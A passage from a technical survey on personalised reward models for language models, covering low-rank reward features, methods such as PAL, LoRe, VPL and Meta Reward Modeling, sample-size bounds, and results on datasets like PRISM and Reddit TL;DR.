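| Reward factorisation (Shenfeld and colleagues) | A network that outputs k features | k weights, positive or negative, kept small by a penalty |
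| PAL (Chen and colleagues) | A mapping into a space, and K prototypes | K weights, none negative, adding up to 1 |
| Shared adapters (Liu and colleagues) | One of two thin correction matrices | The other correction matrix |

A model may need more features if its weights cannot be negative. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 60 users, some of whom liked what others disliked. With a single feature, their model, which allows negative weights, reached a pairwise accuracy of 89.0%. LoRe, which does not, reached only 50.9% because it could not represent opposite preferences with one feature. With two features LoRe reached 88.8%, since the second can be the opposite of the first. The restriction therefore at most doubles k, the number of features.

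The developer also has to choose k. If it is too small, the features miss some tastes, and if it is too large, each user has more weights to estimate. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features the model may turn into separate models, one for each rater. When Shenfeld and colleagues allowed 40 comparisons per new user on a version of PRISM, adding features beyond the sixth brought little improvement. In the low-rank approximation they used to start training, components beyond a similar number accounted for little of the variation in the choices, which developers could check before training anything.

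### How many comparisons the theory requires

The earliest of these results concern ideal points without prototypes. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) assumed that all users share a sense of which items are similar, expressed as a distance measure on d-dimensional items, but that each user has their own ideal point. The distance measure has d(d + 1)/2 unknowns and each ideal point has d. With d = 100, a single user would need to give at least 5,150 comparisons to determine both. If 1,000 users share the distance measure, the minimum falls to an average of about 105 each. These counts assume that every answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is to the user's ideal point, which no real choice does. They still show that sharing divides the comparisons needed for the distance measure among all users, leaving each user with the d comparisons needed to locate their own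 ideal point.

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) proved in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if each user gives d comparisons or fewer, and the items have no special structure, the data contain no information about the shared distance measure. This holds even with infinitely many users and exact answers. Each new user adds at most d answers but also d unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal point, so under any distance measure, every user has some ideal point that fits all of their answers.

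With 60 comparisons per user and 100 qualities, the running example would fall below this threshold. The low-rank assumption avoids the problem by limiting each user to five unknowns. In principle, five of a user's 60 answers are enough to determine the weights, and the other 55 give information about the shared features. But by the same counting argument, there is a new threshold at k, the number of shared features. If every user gives k answers or fewer, almost any set of k features can fit them all, unless the developer restricts the weights in some other way. Bose and colleagues used a version of PRISM with fewer than four training examples per user, which would be below the threshold for a model with five features.

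Wang, So and Vinayak found another solution, which relies on structure in the items. If the items fall into categories that each vary in only a few dimensions, a handful of comparisons within one category gives information about the distance measure there. Combining this information across enough categories recovers the whole measure.

Chen and colleagues proved that prototypes reduce the requirement per user from the order of D, the number of dimensions in which PAL represents responses, to the order of K. Suppose N seen users give m comparisons each. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average loss of the fitted model on new pairs exceeds that of the best model of the same form by at most

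√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm)).

Once N is well above D², this is close to √(K/m), the same form as the √(5/60) in the running example. But with D = 100, K = 5 and N = 1,000, the numerator is 15,500, of which 10,000 is D², the term for learning the mapping. PAL therefore needs more users than a model with linear features before the shared part stops dominating the numerator.

For an unseen user who gives m comparisons, the corresponding bound is

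√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K/m).

Only the second term shrinks as the new user answers more questions. The first term depends on the number of seen users, because it reflects how well the mapping and prototypes carry over from them to the new user. Both results assume a linear mapping and items drawn uniformly from a sphere, but real responses are not distributed that way.

Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that low-rank structure holds exactly. Let d₁ × d₂ be the size of the weight matrix under correction, let k be the width of the thin matrices, and let N users give n comparisons each. For user i, the expected reward of the learned policy falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of

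√( k(d₁/N + d₂) / (νn) + (1/ν)√(T/N) + e_i ),

again ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ν is large when users' true corrections make substantial use of all k shared directions, T measures how much of everybody's corrections lies outside those directions, and e_i measures the same for user i alone. More comparisons shrink only the first term. The other two vanish only if low-rank structure holds exactly.

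According to the first term, the number of comparisons each user needs is proportional to d₁d₂ if the developer trains the full matrix for each user, to k(d₁ + d₂) with a separate adapter for each user, and to k(d₁/N + d₂) with the shared one. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 and k = 8, these come to about 16.8 million, 65,500 and, with five users, 39,300. These figures are worst-case orders of magnitude, but their ratios are informative. Most of the saving comes from replacing the full matrix with thin ones. Sharing one of the thin matrices can at most halve what remains here, however many users there are, because each user still needs their own matrix of 8 × 4,096 numbers.

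### Tests with planted tastes

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on 500 simulated users who were absent from training, each with 13 likes or dislikes. The model, built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1, was not given the 13 underlying features and had to learn its own. With 32 or more learned features, its accuracy hardly fell as tastes became more varied, while a shared model's accuracy fell. Thirty comparisons were enough to adapt the model well to a new user, and more helped only slightly. With 10, it predicted about 70% of choices correctly.

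The weaker result at 10 comparisons is expected because identifying one of 8,192 equally common preference patterns takes at least 13 answers. The good result at 30 is more surprising, since the model had 32 weights to fit and the √(k/n) rule would predict an error of about 1. But ranking two responses correctly only requires the error to be smaller than the true difference between their scores, and these users, unlike real people, always answered consistently.

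Barreto and colleagues also took a shared model trained without rater labels and refitted only its final layer to each new user's 10 comparisons. This did no better than the unchanged shared model. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing users fail to capture how users differ. That makes sense, because if half the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, their preferences cancel out in the pooled loss and training doesn't lead the model to represent adverbs. The layer's size may also have contributed, since the 10 comparisons had to determine about 2,000 weights in this Gemma model, rather than weights for only 32 features.

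The features also helped with choosing responses. Two larger Gemma models wrote 40 responses to each test prompt, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. Users preferred the responses selected by the reward-feature model, adapted with 30 comparisons, more often than those selected by the shared model, and the difference grew as the number of responses to choose from increased.

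A more realistic version of the experiment used existing reward models as simulated users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. Barreto and colleagues trained on all but one of them and adapted to the last with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat the shared model in most cases. The researchers had first kept only the examples on which at least three simulated users disagreed with the majority, so the test contained much more disagreement than the original data.

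Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits such as a preference for short or for formal answers. Their factorised model outperformed a shared one after about five answers from a new user. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match it. They also measured how often a language-model judge, playing the user, preferred a personalised response to the original model's. This comparison included variational preference learning (VPL), Poddar and colleagues' method, which uses a neural network to infer a user's tastes from their answers.

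| Answers from the new user | Reward factorisation | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL matched reward factorisation at five answers, then stopped improving. Logistic regression can keep refining the weights as answers accumulate, but a handful of answers leaves them poorly determined. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing low-rank methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and producing a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) addresses part of the problem by learning a good starting point for the weights from earlier users.

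PAL did much better in Chen and colleagues' tests on Reddit TL;DR. Given 10 comparisons from each unseen user, it predicted 91.6% of their choices, close to its 92.8% for seen users. The alternatives, which could not adapt to unseen users, predicted about 55%. However, their version of the dataset replaces the workers' own choices with a rule based on length. Most simulated users prefer the longer summary and the rest prefer the shorter one. The 10 comparisons therefore only had to show which of two groups a user belonged to, and the researchers had given PAL exactly two prototypes.

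A personalised model can be more accurate than an earlier model for reasons other than personalisation. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, PAL scored 70.5% on test pairs that did not overlap with earlier training data, while the leading shared model scored 68.0%. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL can beat earlier models there even with a single prototype, which gives every user the same reward. They suspect that strict labelling instructions had removed most of the disagreement from such datasets.

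### Tests with real people

Liu and colleagues used the real choices of the five most active TL;DR workers, with 5,373 training comparisons from each. With the language model Llama-3 8B, their shared adapters reached 74.65% accuracy, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. The test set had 6,190 comparisons, so chance could produce differences of nearly a percentage point, and the GPT-J result in particular is weak evidence. In both cases the best variant did some training on everyone's pooled data before learning the individual matrices. Because each person gave thousands of comparisons on a narrow task, we can infer little from the experiment about users who supply only a few dozen.

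Shenfeld and colleagues showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, with two responses per prompt. They used each volunteer's first 15 choices to estimate that person's weights on features learned entirely from simulated users. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between a standard GPT-4o response and a version adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The test did not include versions adapted to another volunteer's weights, so it does not show how much of the gain came from knowing the individual and how much from changes that most people would like.

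The most striking published results for unseen users are those of Bose and colleagues. The table shows the pairwise accuracies.

| Dataset | Comparisons per unseen user | Shared model | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 3.9 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

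If the PRISM figure is right, about four comparisons from a new person raised accuracy by ten percentage points, and LoRe predicted new people's preferences exactly as well as those of people in its training data. Both results would be remarkable, given how little four answers can reveal.

Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies. They report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected those numbers. The LoRe column is therefore unreliable until someone repeats the experiments on corrected data.

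In their own tests on corrected data, low-rank personalisation gave no benefit. They split each user's weights into a part common to the population and an individual deviation, so that they could test the model without the deviations. They used PRISM, with 1,029 users, and a sample of 200 people from Community Alignment, a preference dataset collected in five countries. Half of those 200 people had supplied at least 225 comparisons. On Community Alignment, the full model was three percentage points more accurate than the existing reward model it started from, which scored 64.0%. Removing every individual deviation changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the gain came from the common part. On both datasets, a model fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a model fitted to somebody else.

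LoRe did 3.2 points worse than the starting model. It fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons but predicted only about 61% of new ones, which is clear overfitting. Low rank was not enough to prevent this, because each shared feature was itself a combination of 4,096 numbers. The model of Eldagla and colleagues used the same 4,096 numbers but penalised large rewards more effectively. It fitted 72.5% of the training comparisons and predicted 67% of new ones.

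Adapting to new users from a few comparisons did not help either. Eldagla and colleagues learned the features from 140 Community Alignment users, then fitted individual deviations for the other 60 using 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. This never beat giving those 60 the population's weights. With five comparisons it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and with more the difference shrank towards zero.

The researchers planted artificial tastes to check that their method could find individual ones. In the simulated population of 60 users, a single reward function predicted 52% of choices and each user's own function predicted 91%. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. There was therefore enough data per person to detect a strong, simple individual taste, but the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed tastes that were weaker or took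 a different form.

The frozen reward model is another possible explanation. Its developers trained it on pooled comparisons, and Barreto and colleagues found that features learned this way were no use for telling users apart. If pooled training discarded the qualities that people disagree about, no choice of weights could recover them. The artificial preference in PRISM doesn't rule this out, because the researchers inserted it directly into the frozen model's output. Training the whole network on comparisons labelled by rater would be a better test, but Barreto and colleagues did this with simulated users.

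### Tastes outside the shared features

A low-rank model cannot learn a taste that its features do not capture. Suppose the features capture length, tone and level of detail, and a new user cares mostly about humour. Logistic regression will find the weights on those features that best fit the user's choices, and more answers will only make the estimates of those weights more precise.

In the running example, the low-rank model's error after n comparisons is about √(c² + 5/n), where c is the typical size of the part of a user's score differences that the five features miss. With c = 0.4, the error is 0.49 after 60 comparisons and 0.41 after 600, and it never falls below 0.4. A separate model with all 100 weights has no such floor and would become more accurate than the low-rank model at about 600 comparisons. If a user differs from the population only in ways that the features miss, adaptation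 doesn't help, because the low-rank model has the same floor as the shared one, plus the noise from estimating five weights.

PAL and LoRe have a tighter limit. Their weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so every user must lie somewhere between the prototypes or basis rewards. If one prototype favours fairly short answers and another favours fairly long ones, no mixture of the two represents someone who wants a single sentence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to users outside this range, and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of user appear.

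More answers from the new user cannot extend the features, so any improvement has to come from the people in the training data. Kang (2026) proved in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that if these people's weights vary in every direction that could change which response is best for someone, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates has a limited total loss, however long it runs. Otherwise, the total loss keeps growing for every learner in a broad class.

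## How many people, and how different, must the training data include?

A thousand comparisons can come from ten people or from a thousand. If the model is meant to serve people outside the training data, the larger group is usually better, because extra answers from the same ten people reveal little about everyone else. But if each person gives only one answer, the developer cannot learn which tastes occur together in the same person, and a personalised model depends on that information. The developer therefore needs many people who differ in relevant ways, and several answers linked to each of them.

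### More people or more answers

Barreto and colleagues analysed a developer who draws m raters at random from a population and collects n comparisons from each. Take a fixed model c that predicts choices, with its loss on each comparison capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The developer can measure L_S(c), the average loss on the training comparisons, but cares about L_D(c), the average over the whole population. Proposition 1 of their paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

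|L_D(c) − L_S(c)| ≤ (1/(3m)) · [g + √(g² + 18gm · (V_within/n + V_between))],

where g = ln(2/δ). V_within measures how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people. V_between measures how much people's average losses differ from one another.

Collecting more answers per rater shrinks only the V_within term. If a model suits some people and not others, a sample of ten raters may include too many of the people it suits, and asking those ten people more questions doesn't correct that. With the number of raters m fixed, the bound levels off above zero as the number of answers per rater n grows, but it falls towards zero at a rate of 1/√m as raters are added, even with one answer per person.

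The table applies the formula with δ = 0.05, V_within = 0.05 and V_between = 0.01. The last column gives the standard deviation of the training loss, √((V_within/n + V_between)/m), which is the typical size of the error.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.274 | 0.032 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.273 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
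| 1,000 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.008 |

With 1,000 comparisons in total, the bound is about twelve times larger for ten raters than for a thousand, but the typical error is only about four times larger. The bound is looser for small groups because it allows for rare, very large losses that a sample of ten raters could miss. Even if both variances were zero, the bound would be 0.246 for ten raters.

On either measure, a few people who each give many comparisons are a poor substitute for a larger number of people. With the same variances, 40 workers who give 4,000 comparisons each, like those selected from Reddit TL;DR, leave a bound of 0.084. A hundred people who give ten each leave a smaller bound, with 1,000 comparisons in total instead of 160,000. In the running example, collecting 60 comparisons instead of one from each of 1,000 users only about halves the bound, from 0.022 to 0.010.

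For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when a rater is drawn at random for each one, though Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible. Recruiting people also costs money. If each extra person costs as much as r comparisons, the typical error for a given budget is smallest when each person makes n = √(r · V_within/V_between) comparisons. With r = 20 and the variances above, n is ten.

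### From a fixed model to a fitted one

Proposition 1 applies to a model chosen before the developer sees the data. Training instead searches a large class of models for the one with the lowest training loss, and some models will fit well by luck. Barreto and colleagues deal with this in Proposition 2, which replaces g with

g_α = ln(2|C_α|/δ).

Here |C_α| is the smallest number of representative models needed for every model in the class to have losses within α of a representative's. The fitted model's true loss then exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most twice the new bound, plus 4α.

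Suppose a million representatives are enough and the variances stay the same. Leaving out the 4α, the limit on the excess loss is 0.10 for 1,000 raters with one comparison each. For ten raters with 100 comparisons each, the limit is 2.4, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1.

Personalised models complicate this further, because each new rater adds a new set of weights and so enlarges the class. Barreto and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the fitting of weights as part of the model's operation. To predict a user's choice, the model first fits the weights to a handful of that user's other comparisons. Only the shared features then count towards the size of the class. But a developer who trains this way can't collect just one answer per person, because every rater must provide that handful plus at least one more comparison to predict.

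### What unlinked answers leave out

Imagine a population in which half the people like short, formal answers and the other half like long, casual ones. In a second population, half like short, casual answers and half like long, formal ones. If everyone feels equally strongly about both qualities, every possible pair of responses splits both populations 50/50. For each user with weights w there is another with weights −w, and

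½σ(t) + ½σ(−t) = ½

whatever the score difference t. A population with no preferences at all would produce the same data.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that one comparison per anonymous user cannot identify the distribution of tastes, even with infinitely many users. A model trained on such data could not predict from a new user's preference for short answers whether they want formal ones.

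Two linked answers per person are enough to tell these two populations apart. Each person could choose between two responses that differ only in length, and between another two that differ only in formality. If each difference shifts the score by 1, 61% of people in the population where short goes with formal would choose either short and formal or long and casual, compared with 39% in the other population.

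How many linked answers a developer needs in general depends on what they want to learn. To find out whether people really disagree or merely answer inconsistently, it is enough to ask the same person the same question twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that

D_diff − D_same = τ/2,

where D_diff is the chance that two different people give different answers to a question, and D_same is the chance that one person does so when asked twice. With answers coded as +1 and −1, τ is the variance between people's average answers, which measures lasting disagreement.

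In the earlier example, seven people out of ten choose the first response in a pair, so two people drawn at random from a large population disagree 42% of the time. If everyone has a 70% chance of choosing the first response each time they are asked, one person asked twice also gives different answers 42% of the time, so τ is 0. If 70% of people always choose the first response and 30% never do, nobody changes their answer and τ is 0.84. If people repeat an answer because they remember it, disagreement between people will look more lasting than it is.

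To estimate τ for a single question to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 3,500 people who answer twice and 14,000 who answer once. These numbers are conservative. If opinion is evenly split and the average answer is already well known, ordinary sampling error suggests that about 400 people answering twice would be enough.

A 70/30 split can also arise when 40% of people firmly prefer the first response and the other 60% have no preference but have to pick one. Asking the same person the same question again cannot show whether they are guessing or have a real preference that wavers, but offering a "no preference" option can. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions that called for treating disagreement as noise, personalising, or asking the user for more information. With anonymous comparisons alone, their decision rule did little better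 than chance. It reliably identified all three cases only when the data included both repeated answers and a "no preference" option.

Linked answers also matter to a developer who wants a single policy with the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues found that even minimal information about the annotators improves such a policy.

### Three options instead of two

Chidambaram and colleagues found that the mix of tastes can be learned without linking separate answers from the same person if each person chooses among three responses. For example, the two populations above could be offered a long casual response, a short casual one and a long formal one. In the population where people who like short responses also like formal ones, about 37% would choose the long casual response, because half the people dislike both brevity and formality. In the other population, everyone likes one of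 those two qualities, so only 24% would choose it.

Chidambaram and colleagues base their general result on a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in 2012. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that choices follow the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model, and that the features vary enough across questions. Under these assumptions, one choice from each of infinitely many people is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights that people give the features. It is not enough to identify each person's weights, so each user still has to answer enough questions to estimate theirs. A low-rank model also has to learn the features themselves.

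Learning the shared features from two-way answers requires several answers linked to each person, and how many depends on k, the number of features. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) studies a closely related problem, in which many yes-or-no tasks share an unknown linear map from d dimensions to k, and each task has its own flat boundary between yes and no. If each person is a task, k + 2 answers per person are enough to learn the map, but k + 1 are not, however many people take part. For k + 1 points in general position, every possible pattern of answers fits some flat boundary, so the answers give no information about the map.

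For five features, this means seven answers per person. The threshold may be one lower for comparisons, because swapping the two responses must reverse the prediction, so the boundary has to pass through the origin. That would agree with the earlier counting argument, in which k answers per person were too few.

Working this close to the threshold requires a very large number of people. The number of tasks in the theorem, where each person is a task, is d · (1/ε)^O(k). Here d is the number of raw qualities, k is the number of features and ε is the error in the learned map. If the exponent were exactly k, then 100 raw qualities, five features and an error of 0.1 would require 10 million people. Even then, seven answers from each person would be too few to predict any one person's choices accurately.

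A few ratings or other numerical answers per person can also be enough. *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization* (2021) analyses linear regression tasks that share a small number of directions. When the number of directions is fixed, the number of answers its method needs per task grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. An earlier analysis had required about as many answers per task as there are raw dimensions, which is enough to solve each task separately.

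### How different the people must be

Large numbers of people and linked answers are not enough if the people are too alike. Suppose every training user values detail twice as much as warmth, although some care more strongly than others about both. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, while response B scores 1 for detail and 2 for warmth. For a user with weights of 2 on detail and 1 on warmth, both responses are worth 4, and every other training user also values them equally. The model can therefore learn only the combination 2 × detail + warmth from this data.

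A new user who cares only about warmth, with a weight of 1, would choose B 88% of the time, but the model predicts 50%, and no weight on its one learned feature can change that. Recruiting people with a different ratio would help, but another thousand with the same ratio would not. Disagreement between people makes a fixed model's average loss harder to estimate, because it increases V_between, but it also provides the evidence needed to separate one feature from another.

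Kang expresses the second effect as a condition on the users' weights. Suppose a candidate model has nearly the right weights w_i for every user i, but its features are wrong by g(x, y). The resulting error in user i's score is about w_i · g, and its average square over users is

gᵀGg, with G = E[w_i w_iᵀ].

The condition requires the average of this quantity over prompts and responses to stay above a fixed positive number for every such candidate that would pick a wrong response for someone. A simple way to satisfy it is for the users' weights to span all k dimensions. In the example above, they span only one, so a model that overstates a response's detail by 1 and understates its warmth by 2 has w · g = 2 − 2 = 0 for every training user, and their choices cannot reveal the mistake.

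The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The set of users is finite, and the learner receives comparisons from all of them. The true reward function belongs to a known, bounded class of candidates. For every user and almost every prompt, the best response must beat all the others by at least a fixed amount, which excludes near-ties. Kang measures regret, the reward lost when the system gives a user the response it ranks highest instead of the one that is truly best for them.

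If the diversity condition holds, the total regret of the simple learner described earlier stays bounded as it keeps collecting comparisons. For a fixed dataset of n comparisons in total, the probability that the fitted model has any regret is at most 2N · e^(−cn), where N and c depend on the class of candidates. Reducing expected regret to ε therefore takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons, and Kang proves that no method can improve on this order in general.

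This is much faster than the d/ε² rule for errors in the scores, because the gap is fixed. Once the errors are smaller than half the gap, the system picks the right response every time. The argument doesn't apply to people who are nearly indifferent between their top two responses.

The number of comparisons needed can still be large. If scores lie between −1 and 1, and every model that picks a wrong response has an expected loss at least 0.1 above the true model's, Kang's formula gives a c of about 0.00001. Each tenfold reduction in ε then takes another 214,000 comparisons in total. That is a worst-case guarantee, but the simulations also needed a lot of data. With ten users and ten features, the most successful of three runs made its last mistake after about 103,000 comparisons, or roughly 10,000 per user. In every run, more than 99% of the regret came in the first half of 400,000 rounds.

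### What happens when diversity is missing

Kang also proves that if the diversity condition fails, total regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as log T. This holds for every learner whose chance of sampling any response stays within a fixed factor of the original language model's. Together, the two results would make diversity necessary and sufficient for bounded regret.

But the paper's assumptions rule out the case in which diversity fails. One lemma shows that, under those assumptions, any candidate that picks wrong responses must also predict the users' choices worse by some minimum amount. A separate theorem shows that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition. The condition therefore always holds where the theorem applies, and the logarithmic lower bound covers no cases. The result for fixed datasets does not use the condition, and the simulations include no population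 that violates it.

Kang measures regret on the same users who supply the comparisons. A mistake in the features that changes none of these users' scores cannot change which response is best for any of them. In the example of detail and warmth, the model serves every training user correctly and fails only the newcomer with a different ratio. The theorem therefore does not show that a lack of diversity harms seen users, and its regret measure leaves out unseen ones.

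The example shows why diversity among training users matters for unseen users. Kang likens the condition to one in transfer learning theory, where the training tasks must cover the directions that later tasks will need. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020), a paper in that literature, gives upper and lower bounds on the data needed to learn shared linear features and transfer them to a new task.

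Including people whose tastes span every direction is only a minimum, because the model will learn a direction poorly if few of them care about it. Suppose that in the running example just 10 of the 1,000 users care about warmth separately from detail. Only their 600 comparisons help determine how warmth depends on the 100 underlying qualities. Even if the developer knew those users' weights, the rough √(d/n) rule gives an error of √(100/600), or 0.41, compared with 0.04 for something that all 60,000 comparisons help determine. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 10,000 comparisons from people with this taste, or 167 such people at 60 comparisons each. If they make up 1% of the population, the developer would need to recruit about 16,700 people at random to find that many.

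## How does experience with earlier users let a model adapt to a new one from a few answers?

Ten answers from a new user reveal little by themselves. They are more useful to a developer who already has data from a thousand other people, because that data shows which tastes are common and how widely people vary. Answers that point to a common taste probably reflect a real preference, while noise is a likelier explanation for answers that point to a very rare one. Few-shot adaptation methods, which fit a model to a new user from a small number of comparisons, weigh the new answers against these expectations. Some use a formula, and others train a network on many earlier users until it learns to weigh them in a similar way.

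### Partial pooling

Suppose people differ in a single taste, such as how much they value brevity. Across the population this taste has mean m and variance t², and each answer measures a user's taste with an error of variance s². If both distributions are normal, the best estimate after n answers with average ȳ is

m + [n / (n + s²/t²)] · (ȳ − m).

Statisticians call this partial pooling. The fraction in square brackets is the weight on the user's own data. If s²/t² is 20, ten answers get a weight of one third, so the estimate moves a third of the way from the population's average to the user's own average.

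The expected squared error is t² for the population average, s²/n for the user's own average and s²/(n + s²/t²) for the pooled estimate. The table gives these errors as multiples of t², with s²/t² = 20.

| Answers from the user | Population average | User's own average | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

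The user's own average is more accurate than the population average only after 20 answers. If m, t² and s² are right, the pooled estimate is never worse than either. After n answers, the pooled estimate has the same error as the user's own average would have after n + 20, so knowing the population helps as much as 20 extra answers from each user, however many they give.

The same calculation applies to a low-rank model. With five known features and a typical gap of 0.5 between a user's score differences and the population's, weights fitted to the user alone also broke even with the shared model at 20 comparisons. If the five user weights vary independently and by the same amount, the typical error after ten comparisons is 0.5 for the shared model, 0.71 for weights fitted to the user alone and 0.41 for pooled weights.

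### Users unlike the population

Partial pooling is best on average, but not for every user. For a user whose taste lies c standard deviations from the mean, its expected squared error after ten answers is (4c² + 2)/9 in the same units. At c = 3 the error is 4.2, compared with 9 for the population average and 2 for an estimate from the user's answers alone. Partial pooling needs 48 answers to reduce this user's error to 1, whereas the estimate from the user's answers alone needs 20.

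After ten answers, pooling does worse than the user's own average for the roughly 5% of people more than two standard deviations from the mean. It also does worse than the population average for the 47% of people closest to the mean, because noise in their answers moves the estimate away from a value that was already nearly right. The developer cannot tell in advance who these people are.

A wrong estimate of t², the variation between people, also increases the error. A developer who thinks t² is a quarter of its true value gives ten answers a weight of only one ninth, and the average error rises from 0.67 to 0.81. A developer who thinks t² is four times its true value gives them a weight of two thirds, and the error rises to 1, which is no better than ignoring the user's answers.

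### Learning a starting point

Meta-learning applies the same idea to models too complicated for such a formula. During training, the model repeatedly adapts to earlier users from a few of their comparisons, and the developer adjusts it so that it adapts better. Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, does this for a low-rank model by learning a starting point w₀ for the user weights.

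Each training step draws two users and splits each one's comparisons into a support set (10%) and a query set (90%). Starting from w₀, it takes one gradient step on the support set:

w_i = w₀ − α∇L_i(w₀; support).

It then measures the loss of the adapted weights w_i on the query set and adjusts w₀ and the shared features to reduce that loss. Training therefore improves the model's predictions after it adapts, whereas ordinary training would improve its predictions at w₀. For a new user, the developer takes one or a few gradient steps from w₀ on the comparisons that user has supplied.

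A gradient step resembles partial pooling. In the one-dimensional example, a step of size α from m moves the estimate a fraction αn/s² of the way towards ȳ, and a suitable α gives exactly the pooled estimate.

Meta Reward Modeling also gives more weight in training to users it predicts badly, because a shared starting point suits unusual users least. It multiplies each user's query loss L_i by σ((L_i − τ)/0.5), where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is the median loss in the batch. The weight is 0.73 for a user whose loss is 0.5 above the median and 0.27 for one whose loss is 0.5 below it.

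The gains are small. Across 20 random divisions of the users, the method correctly predicted an average of 64.9% of unseen PRISM users' choices, compared with 64.2% for a shared model built on the same frozen reward model. Without meta-learning, accuracy fell to 63.1%, below the shared model's, as one would expect when a user's weights have to be learned from scratch from a few comparisons. Without the extra emphasis on badly predicted users, accuracy was 64.5%.

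That emphasis raised accuracy on the worst-predicted tenth of unseen users from 37.2% to 37.9%, which is well within the variation between runs. Accuracy below chance may also reflect bad luck rather than strange tastes. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting every choice correctly and each user had eight test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 34%.

Some of the gain over the shared model may not come from personalisation. With a single base reward function, every user gets the same ranking unless a weight becomes negative. Yet *One Adapts to Any* reports that using two base functions instead of one improved accuracy only slightly, and that adding more had no noticeable effect.

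### Inferring a user code

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, replaces the gradient steps with a second network, called an encoder. The encoder takes a handful of a user's comparisons and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over a user code z, a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers in the language experiments. The reward network then receives z along with each response. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

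−log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) + β · KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z) is the encoder's distribution for this user, p(z) is the distribution assumed before seeing any answers, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart they are. Like the population average in partial pooling, the KL term pulls every code towards the typical one, so a code moves away only if this improves the predictions enough. However, Poddar and colleagues set β to zero in their UltraFeedback tests, which removes the pull.

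The researchers paired each training comparison with four or eight different samples of the same user's answers, so that the encoder trained on many short histories. The model then needs no further training for a new user, because one pass through the encoder produces the user's code. On UF-P-2, where the two simulated users always disagree, the GPT-2 version predicted 74.8% of choices from eight answers, while the shared model did no better than chance. On UF-P-4, with four users and two to eight answers, it predicted 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the shared model. The personalised model still beat the shared one on UF-P-2 when the researchers reversed a quarter of the user's answers, and longer histories made it more robust to such errors.

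### When user codes collapse

The encoder can also fail completely. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL often undergoes posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every user the same code and the reward network does not use it, so the model becomes one shared model for all users.

They suggest two reasons why the reward network ignores the code. First, a few noisy answers to varied prompts are hard to compress into a useful code, so the code is unreliable early in training and the network learns to do without it. Second, the network also sees the full prompt and response, from which it can already predict many choices. Once the code no longer helps, the KL term is lowest when every user has the typical code, and nothing in training makes the codes differ again.

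Kim and Kim tested for collapse by reversing all of a user's answers to simulate a user with opposite tastes. If the encoder was working, the mean of the code changed sign and its variance stayed the same, but if it had collapsed, neither changed. They also measured the share of active units, which are entries in the code that vary noticeably between users. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units with either of two Llama models at any of three values of β, and its accuracy matched the shared model's.

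However, active units do not guarantee better predictions. On UF-P-2, at the setting that suited VPL best, about 90% of the code's entries were active, yet with the smaller Llama model VPL predicted 62.4% of choices and the shared model 62.3%. The codes differed between users but did not help predict their choices. A shared model could not score 62% if the two kinds of user always disagreed, so they must agree on many pairs in this version of UF-P-2.

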